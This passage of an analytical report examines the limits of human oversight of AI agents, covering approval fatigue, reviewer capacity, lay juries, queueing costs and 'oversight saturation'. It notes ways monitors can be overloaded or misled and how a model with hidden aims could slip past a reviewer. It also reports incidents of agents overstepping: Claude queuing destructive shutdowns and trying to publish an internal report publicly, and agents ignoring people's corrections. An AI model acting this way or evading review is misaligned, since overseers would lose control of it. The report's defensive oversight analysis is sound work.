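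The same problem could take a different form in a debate. If the AI system is nearly always right, the debater who argues against its answer nearly always loses. A judge who notices this could save time by skipping the exchange and siding with the debater who defends the answer, and would still be right nearly every time.

### The dispute over parole judges

The best-known study of tired judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 parole-board rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

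Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account.

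Glöckner offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with short cases, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue.

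A planner shouldn't rely on the fall from 65% to almost nothing, which is far larger than the effects in most psychology experiments. The study also measured how lenient the judges were, not how accurate. Since nobody knows which prisoners deserved parole, the late refusals could have been better decisions than the early approvals.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask

More direct evidence comes from users of AI coding agents, many of which need the user's permission before they run a command or change a file outside a set area. After many routine requests, users may start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

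Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of the agent's requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. OpenAI lets a second AI system review its coding agent's requests, and that reviewer approves about 99%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user. The AI reviewer rejected seven of these. If those seven were the only ones that should have been rejected, a user who approved all 720 without reading them would have been right 99% of the time.

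Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported its decision to let an AI system take over most approvals. That system blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so they had less to lose than a real user. Fatigue explains only part of their failures, since they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, and most of them seem not to have been reading closely from the start.

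Many users avoid approval requests altogether. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

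*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Asking users for approval does not guarantee protection. In one condition of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

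Review of finished code shows a similar but weaker trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between each person's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

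The AI-written code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit is the better explanation because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, but better code would also need fewer comments.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows this with a simple model. A reviewer's reliability r is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. It depends on how many actions they have already reviewed (the load) and how many they can handle before tiring (the capacity C):

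r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

With a capacity of C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points. The 50th review is 25 above capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. Reliability falls to 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

An automated guard scores each action for risk and decides which ones the reviewer sees. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go ahead without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is exhausted when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried different cut-offs on a set of 125 actions:

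| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, sending 80 of the 125 actions (64%) to the reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all 125 let through 57%. The extra 45 reviews took more human time and made the result worse. Someone could exploit this weakness by overloading a reviewer to get a harmful action approved.

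No people took part, and the results follow from the formula Turan chose. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, and they recover when they rest, which the formula doesn't allow for. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary use, which would also make it harder for a reviewer to stay attentive. The percentages are therefore no guide to real systems. Measurements of how quickly real reviewers tire could replace the assumed numbers.

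Splitting the review among several people is a remedy that follows from the model, though *Oversight Has a Capacity* leaves it out. If five people each reviewed 25 of the actions, none would exceed a capacity of 25, and in the model they would catch everything. The total would still be 125 judgments, but a jury pool can share the same hours among more people, which gives it an advantage over the single user who normally approves an agent's actions.

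### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage lasts longer than a working day. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. An AI agent's user likewise stops doing the task and loses track of the details, but must still step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

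They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version on it. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training produces more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. Lay judges whose verdicts train an AI system could have the same effect. If they begin to reward whichever debater is easier to read, the system will learn to write that way.

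Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a step in a long plan already under way. They agree that better explanations would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations in detail and an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. They also dispute the suggestion that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because training on people's preferences can't be relied on if tired people supply the preferences.

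The argument about lost skills applies less to lay judges than to professionals. A programmer who stops writing code may forget how to spot a bug, but a lay judge never had that expertise. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite also concerns people who use AI for their own work, and some of it is self-reported. Someone who judges debates for 20 hours and then leaves has little time to lose a skill. Experts who check flagged cases or write the test questions are at greater risk because they may do that work for years.

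### Why a judge may not try

Even a well-rested judge may see little point in reading closely. Suppose 11 people vote on a debate, and each is right 57.6% of the time, as in the basic experiment by Carro and colleagues. One person's vote decides the result only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about 22% of the time. Careful reading makes that person's vote 7.6 percentage points more likely to be right than a random guess, so it raises the panel's chance of being right by 22% of 7.6 points, or about 1.7 points. A judge would have to read about 60 debates carefully, on average, to correct one verdict.

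| Judges on the panel | Chance that one vote decides the verdict | Debates read per verdict corrected | Reading time at 11 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 27 | 5 hours |
| 11 | 22% | 60 | 11 hours |
| 115 | 2% | 670 | 120 hours |

Lay judges on a panel face the same problem as voters in an election, who have little reason to study the candidates because a single vote almost never matters. Small panels reduce this problem because each vote counts for more. But the panel's verdict may also matter little, since it is one of thousands in a random audit, and in training it only slightly adjusts a system that learns from many others. The judges will probably never find out whether their verdict was right.

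People don't decide how hard to work only by such calculations. Taobao's jurors vote without pay, presumably because many of them find the cases interesting or want a fairer marketplace. But they volunteered, and a lottery also picks people who don't enjoy the work.

Careless answers are common in ordinary surveys. *Identifying careless responses in survey data* (Meade and Craig, 2012) estimated that 10% to 12% of the students who filled in a long questionnaire answered carelessly. Some participants in the debate experiments described earlier were also excluded for inattention. Even at 400 words a minute, a 600-word debate takes 90 seconds to read, so anyone who votes after 30 seconds can't have read it all. A minimum time before voting would prevent such early votes, but people could wait it out while doing something else.

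Guessing raises the cost of each verdict because a panel needs more judges to reach the same accuracy. If 20% of judges guess, average accuracy in the example falls from 57.6% to 56.1%. A panel then needs about 180 judges instead of 115 to be right 95% of the time, if judges' mistakes are independent. Organisers would pay for 33 hours of judging per verdict instead of 21.

Some paid workers give the job to an AI model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used one when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the figure at around 30%. The researchers cut this by about half by asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste. Picking the winner of a debate takes only a click, so judges may have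 less reason to use AI than workers writing summaries. Requiring judges to explain their choice in writing ought to encourage thought, but it could also give them more reason to use AI.

Judges who copy the same AI model do a different kind of harm from judges who guess, because they all make the same mistakes. Suppose four members of a panel of 12 ask the same model and get the same answer, while the other eight judge independently. The panel is then worth only about six independent judges. If that model also resembles the AI judge the panel is supposed to check, the two will share mistakes, and their agreement on those mistakes will look like confirmation.

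### What the remedies cost

The company in the earlier example needs 6,600 hours of judging a year for its 3,000 verdicts. The table shows what some common remedies would add to that time. The pause lengths come from experiments, and the other settings are assumptions.

| Remedy | How it would work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short pauses | 30 seconds after every five minutes | +660 |
| Long breaks | Half an hour after every half hour, on paid time | +6,600 |
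| Session limits | One-hour sessions, with five minutes each to settle in | +550 |
| Faster rotation | Eight hours of judging per person instead of 16, after four hours of training | +1,650 |
| Test questions | One question in ten has a known answer | +730 |
| Double review | A second panel judges every case | +6,600 |
| Higher pay | More money for the same work | None |
| Shorter arguments | Six minutes per judgment instead of 11 | −3,000 |

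Breaks have the best evidence, at least for watching dials and lights. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in attention. Such interruptions add a tenth to the hours needed, while Mackworth's half-hour breaks would double them. People who judge at home could take long breaks in their own time, at no cost to the organiser.

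Session limits also cause little inconvenience when nobody has to travel. A sensible limit for debates is still unknown, but organisers could find one by comparing accuracy on test questions early and late in a session. Limiting the number of judgments may work better than limiting time when the questions are very short, such as whether to approve an agent's action.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotation so that no one reviews too much of the AI-written code. Moving trained people between tasks during the day takes almost no extra time, but replacing them sooner means training more people and losing experienced judges. Breaks and session limits reduce the need to shorten their service.

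Test questions can reveal who has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

The test debates used to check whether judges are paying attention have to be easy. If attentive judges are right only 57.6% of the time, it takes about 460 debates with known answers, or 85 hours, to tell one of them reliably from a guesser. If they are right 95% of the time, eight debates are enough. A pass mark of seven out of eight would let through 94% of attentive judges and about 4% of guessers. Someone who judges for 20 hours sees about 109 questions, so making one in ten a test would provide at least eight. But AI models can pass easy tests too. *The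 potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

Planting errors might also make failures seem less rare, though results have been mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases was no better for finding cancers than having two people read each scan. Reading every scan twice doubles the work, so test cases could still be worthwhile if they did nearly as well.

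Higher pay doesn't increase the human time needed, but it costs money. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Organisers can pay for accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. If they instead paid judges for agreeing with the majority, judges would try to predict each other's votes, which would make their mistakes more alike.

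Doubling every judge's pay is worthwhile only if more than about 29% of judges guess, even if the higher pay would end all guessing. This is because a panel's size has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − g)², where g is the share of judges who guess. With 20% guessing, a panel needs about 56% more judges, and hiring them would be cheaper than doubling pay. Test questions that remove most of the guessers would be cheaper than either.

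Shorter arguments are the only remedy in the table that saves time. Cutting each judgment from 11 minutes to six would save 3,000 hours, more than short pauses, session limits and test questions would add in total. If judges are right 65% of the time, a panel needs about 27 of them to be right 95% of the time, which takes five hours at 11 minutes each. At six minutes each, the larger panel needed for less accurate judges would still take less time if accuracy fell to 62%, but not if it fell to 61%. No experiment with lay judges has yet measured how much accuracy falls when arguments are shortened.

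People may also pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different one, not because they saw any danger in it. But anyone who rejected a plan had probably read at least part of it.

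A short question also has to contain what the judge needs to know. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One request named only a setup script, and approving it allowed any code in the script to run. The user could read that request in a second or two but would have to open the script to judge it.

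## Three budgets: training, auditing and live approval

Lay judges could help train an AI system, audit it, or approve its actions as it works. At 11 minutes per judgment, training would take as many hours as 46 to 458 citizens' assemblies, while a typical audit would take fewer hours than two assemblies. Approving everything AI systems do would take billions of hours a day, and many of the judgments would still come too late.

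These figures assume that an assembly supplies 4,000 hours, all spent judging. They leave out training for judges, breaks and the effects of careless judging.

### Training

Irving and Askell guessed that training an artificial general intelligence might take millions to tens of millions of short interactions with people. The table covers one to ten million judgments, with one judge per question because random mistakes partly cancel out over a training run.

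| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| Hours | 183,000 | 550,000 | 1.83 million |
| Assemblies | 46 | 138 | 458 |
| Pay at $16 an hour | $2.9 million | $8.8 million | $29 million |
| Cost at €200 an hour | €37 million | €110 million | €367 million |

The $16 is roughly what Rahman and colleagues paid people in their survey, and the €200 is roughly the full cost of an hour at a national assembly.

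Developers rarely publish how many human labels they use. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. For each label, a person chose the better of two answers. At 11 minutes each, the labels would have taken 260,000 hours, or as long as 65 assemblies, but they probably took much less. So a company has already bought more than a million human judgments, though simpler ones than a debate requires.

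A large developer could afford even the high case. Its pay bill of $29 million is tiny compared with total investment in AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says this year's investment is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

Recruitment would be harder. If each person served for 20 hours, the low case would need about 9,200 people and the high case 92,000. With the acceptance and dropout rates assumed earlier for small juries, a company would have to send between 204,000 and two million invitations. But training judgments aren't urgent, so organisers could spread the work over a year or more. Oregon's jurors serve about 1.2 million hours a year, more than twice what the middle case requires, although the law obliges them to turn up.

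The number of judgments matters most, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. Shorter arguments might halve the time per judgment, but an AI judge that decided nine debates out of ten would save far more time. The number could also be much higher than in the table. The low case would grow to 188 million hours if people had to check 1,024 final claims in each of a million debates, as the protocol by Li and colleagues could require when taken literally. A company that retrained its system every month on a million new judgments would need 2.2 million hours a year, more than the high case.

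### Auditing

An audit needs far fewer judgments, but each verdict matters more, so the table allows 12 judges per case. The number of cases comes from the 3/n rule for random samples in which no failures are found.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate to rule out | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cases | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Hours | 660 | 6,600 | 66,000 |
| Assemblies | 0.17 | 1.65 | 16.5 |

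Some panels will flag good decisions by mistake. If they flagged 5% of the 3,000 cases, and a second panel spent twice as long on each of those, the recheck would add 660 hours. The total would still take fewer than two assemblies, or about five if each assembly could spend only its last third on judging, as in the French end-of-life convention. The pool of 330 jurors described earlier could also cover the 6,600 hours needed before any rechecks.

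The number of hours depends most on the failure rate that the audit has to rule out. Making that rate ten times lower takes ten times as many hours, while using three judges instead of 12 cuts the hours by only three quarters. The number of separate audits has the next largest effect. A company that released four versions a year and wanted separate results for five kinds of work would need 20 audits a year. At 6,600 hours each, they would take 132,000 hours, equivalent to 33 assemblies and close to the low case for training.

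### How many decisions AI systems make

The hours needed for live approval depend on how much AI systems do each day. The closest public count is of chatbot messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that in mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second.

ChatGPT has grown since then. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than a billion users but gave no daily message count. By November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day. It may be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

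Nobody publishes a similar count for agents, which take many steps for each request. Some evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to about 70 model providers. 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) reports that agents and people used equal numbers of tokens there in February 2026. By August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion. OpenRouter uses patterns such as the time between requests to estimate which traffic comes from agents.

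Token counts are a poor measure of how many actions an agent takes, since nearly 70% of the tokens in an average agent request are context that the system has already processed and stored. But 新智元 also notes that one human goal can now set off dozens of rounds of model calls and tool use.

Another estimate starts from the hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. If there were only ten million, and each took one action a minute around the clock, they would take 14.4 billion actions a day. That rate is an assumption, and many agents work faster.

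### Live approval

Few of those actions would need a person's attention. In the earlier example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission, and an AI reviewer rejected seven of the 720. The agent found a safer way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The table applies these proportions to larger numbers of actions.

| What people review | Cases a day | Hours a day, one judge | Hours a day, 12 judges |
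|---|---|---|---|
| One company with a million agent actions a day: only what the agent stops to ask about | 300 | 55 | 660 |
| Ten million agents: only what they stop to ask about | 4.3 million | 790,000 | 9.5 million |
| Ten million agents: every action that needs permission | 1 billion | 190 million | 2.3 billion |
| Every ChatGPT message | 4.3 billion | 790 million | 9.5 billion |
| Ten million agents: every action | 14.4 billion | 2.6 billion | 32 billion |

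With one judge per reply, reviewing every ChatGPT reply would take 158 million people working five hours a day. With panels of 12, it would take everyone on Earth more than an hour a day.

The hours needed depend most on the share of actions that people review. Asking people only about the three in every 10,000 actions left after filtering cuts the hours by a factor of more than 3,000. No plausible change in the number of judges or the length of the arguments could save nearly as much. With that filter, 132 people judging for five hours each could give one company's 300 daily cases a panel of 12. Doing the same for ten million agents would take 1.9 million people.

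The proportions come from an illustrative snapshot of one company's coding agent, so they may not hold for agents that handle money or medical records. The filter also lets some dangerous actions through. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the AI reviewer rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. If that rate held in real use and all 700 daily rejections at the company in the first row were correct, about 75 actions a day that should have been stopped would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

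### Why waits grow before the hours run out

Even a scheme with enough hours in total can keep people waiting, because cases arrive unevenly. If work arrives faster than a panel can do it, the wait keeps growing. Suppose six cases arrive every hour and each takes the panel 11 minutes on average. The panel then gets 66 minutes of work every hour. Even if it worked around the clock, a new case would wait about three days after a month and six days after two months.

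Waits become long even when the panel can keep up. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the panel starts on a case:

average wait = time per case × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of its time that the panel is busy. At 11 minutes per case:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes |
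| 90% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 99% | 18 hours |

The panel can't save up its idle minutes for the next burst of cases. If it is busy 99% of the time instead of 90%, it can decide a tenth more cases, but the average wait is 11 times as long.

Waits would be half as long if every case took exactly 11 minutes. Sharing a queue helps more. Cases wait an average of 99 minutes for a single panel that is busy 90% of the time, but about six minutes when 12 equally busy panels share one queue. Only a large pool of jurors can therefore respond quickly without leaving many people idle.

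Agents may also produce bigger bursts of requests than the formula allows for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how large numbers of agents reacting to the same signal can independently make the same decision at the same moment. If a payment service failed and thousands of agents asked to use another one, their requests would reach the panels together.

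### How quickly people can respond

The next table compares the time people take to respond with the number of actions an agent could take meanwhile, at one a minute.

| Who responds | Time taken | Agent actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A user who clicks on a prompt | 10 seconds (assumed) | None |
| A juror on call, with no queue | 11 minutes | 11 |
| A Taobao panel, first side to seven votes | 73 minutes | 73 |
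| A Taobao panel, first side to 16 votes | 22 hours | 1,320 |
| An average citizens' jury or panel, first meeting to last | 5 weeks | 50,000 |
| A citizens' assembly, recruitment to last meeting | 6 months | 260,000 |

An agent working at this rate would take about a week to complete 10,000 actions. Waiting 73 minutes for each of 720 permissions would add more than five weeks. Waiting for only three verdicts would add less than four hours.

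A user's click is the only response that hardly slows the agent, but it is also the most prone to approval fatigue. An assembly gives the most careful answer but could never rule on a single action in time. Organisers therefore have to decide which actions should wait for human approval.

Bengio and colleagues take this approach in a companion report on agents. They write that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, so people should decide at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. People could review other actions in batches, or watch the agent and step in if needed, with AI systems assisting. They cite a framework from Singapore's government that calls for human approval when the stakes are high, when an action can't be undone, or when the agent behaves unusually or reaches a limit the user has set.

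### Rules set in advance

People spend time writing a rule, but almost none each time an agent follows it. OpenAI explains that users of Codex, its coding agent, can approve a type of action once or for a whole session. An assembly could do something similar for a whole society, for example by deciding what agents may never do with other people's medical records.

Rules can easily be too broad, especially when people write them to avoid interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", a programming language in which an agent can do almost anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule to let certain commands run without approval. It adds that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programming languages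 that allowed nearly as much. In its automatic mode, Anthropic now ignores such broad rules and has an AI system check the commands.

A deliberating assembly would have less reason to write rules just to save itself trouble, but it couldn't foresee every case, so someone would still have to decide the ones its rules didn't clearly cover.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. An assembly could decide how much proof to require. But a clean record is evidence only about the kind of work the agent has done, so an agent that has made 3,000 small purchases correctly may still mishandle its first large transfer.

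### Holding only irreversible actions

If people can undo an action, a mistake usually does less harm than the delay from reviewing every action beforehand. People could therefore review only the actions they can't undo. Anthropic describes one such action inside the company, which its AI reviewer stopped. Claude had begun shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

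Suppose that 30 of the 300 cases a day at the company described earlier can't be undone. One panel of 12 could decide them in five and a half hours, using 66 judgment-hours. But agents also work at night, and keeping 12 people on call around the clock would take 288 person-hours a day. That is more than four times as many, so the overhead o in the formula for judging hours would be about 3.4. Each case would wait only about three minutes on average before the panel began. Over a year, the company would need 105,000 person-hours, or 26 assemblies, and jurors would spend 24,000 of those hours judging. Several companies could share a pool to reduce the idle time.

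It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. In another incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Both were ordinary uploads, but nobody can reliably take back a report once strangers have copied it. The AI reviewer had to know which sites were public to see the difference.

Engineers can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer have to wait for approval. This reduces harm as well as the time people spend judging actions. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into sets that people can undo together.

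### Escalating cases from machines to people

These methods can work together in tiers. Fixed rules settle most actions, an AI reviewer handles what the rules don't cover, and a person or jury sees what remains. Each tier is slower than the one before and takes more human time per case. Assemblies would sit outside the tiers and decide which kinds of case belong in each.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers do this better than the users they replace. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of sessions where an AI reviewer decided. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose to approve actions themselves may have been doing different work. They were also individual users in the middle of a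 task, not jurors with time to read an argument.

People at the last tier see only what the earlier tiers send them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their AI reviewer checks only actions that need permission, so a model with hidden aims could cause harm within its permitted area or make a harmful request look innocent. Testers have also misled the reviewer into approving commands. Lay judges would therefore need to audit a sample of the actions that never reached them. Checking 3,000 of these with panels of 12 would take another 6,600 hours, though no verdict would be urgent.

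### Review afterwards

Reviewing actions after they happen doesn't reduce the number of judgments, but agents don't have to wait for them. Judges can work at a steady pace, and a queue that would make live approval unworkable may do little harm.

Meta's Oversight Board is an example of review after the fact on a very large scale. This group of outside experts hears appeals about what Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram or leaves up. According to its annual report for 2022, it received nearly 1.3 million appeals that year and published 12 decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. Lay panels of 12 would need about 2.8 million hours, or 710 assemblies, to decide all of these appeals at 11 minutes per judgment.

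The Board avoids that burden by choosing cases that raise wider questions. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on each post, and the Board also recommends rule changes that can affect many other posts. A jury could likewise decide a few disputed AI actions each month, and developers could apply its reasoning to similar ones. But most people who appealed would never get a hearing, and someone would have to check that developers were applying the rulings correctly.

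Delay also matters more for AI agents than for most posts. Meta can restore a post that it removed by mistake, although fewer people may see it by then. An agent's mistake can become the basis for further work before anyone reviews it. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which several AI agents were organising an event together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the others treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

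Deleting the file on the first day might have prevented most of this. By the fourth day, the false belief was also in the agents' stored memories. Review afterwards therefore works best when it comes soon enough for people to undo both a mistake and its consequences.

### Stopping by default

Any scheme with a queue needs a rule for cases that nobody has decided in time. An overloaded jury ends up approving actions it has never seen if the rule lets the agent go ahead, while a rule that makes the agent stop causes delay. Stopping is the safer default for irreversible actions, but it has drawbacks.

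The first is lost work, and people may give up safety to avoid it. According to Trębacz and colleagues, users frustrated by approval requests switch to a mode in which the computer enforces no limits on the agent. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks turned off. A jury that regularly took hours to respond would give users more reason to turn off such checks. Someone could also deliberately stop an agent by flooding the jury with pointless cases.

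Stopping an agent can cause damage too. One that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Bengio and colleagues describe a more gradual system from IBM, in which operators first limit how often an agent can use its tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down only in critical cases. Bengio and colleagues also want the controls to sit outside the agent, so that it can't interfere with them.

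Reid and colleagues warn that when an agent stops, any agents it started can keep running with nobody in charge of them. They recommend that stopping an agent should also stop every agent it started, and that each of these should have a time limit in case the stop signal fails to arrive.

### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow. The overseers keep approving actions but check them less and less thoroughly. This can go on for some time before a harmful action gets through, so the absence of incidents doesn't show that oversight is working.

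Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When cases exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. At 11 minutes per judgment, a juror could decide at most 27 cases in a five-hour day. A sensible limit might be lower, and organisations would have to find it by testing, because the report doesn't measure how much a reviewer can handle.

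Queue length alone can't show saturation, because reviewers who stop reading clear cases faster than those who read carefully. A backlog that suddenly disappears may therefore be a bad sign. Reid and colleagues suggest also tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. For example, jurors who once took 11 minutes per case but now decide 60 an hour are spending only a minute on each.

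They also propose having people rejudge past cases with plenty of time, and comparing the results with what reviewers decide at their normal workload. If a panel of 12 spent 22 minutes on each of 200 past cases, it would take 880 person-hours, less than a quarter of what an assembly takes. The panel could still be wrong, but the cases it rejected and busy reviewers had approved would show what kinds of mistakes the workload was causing.
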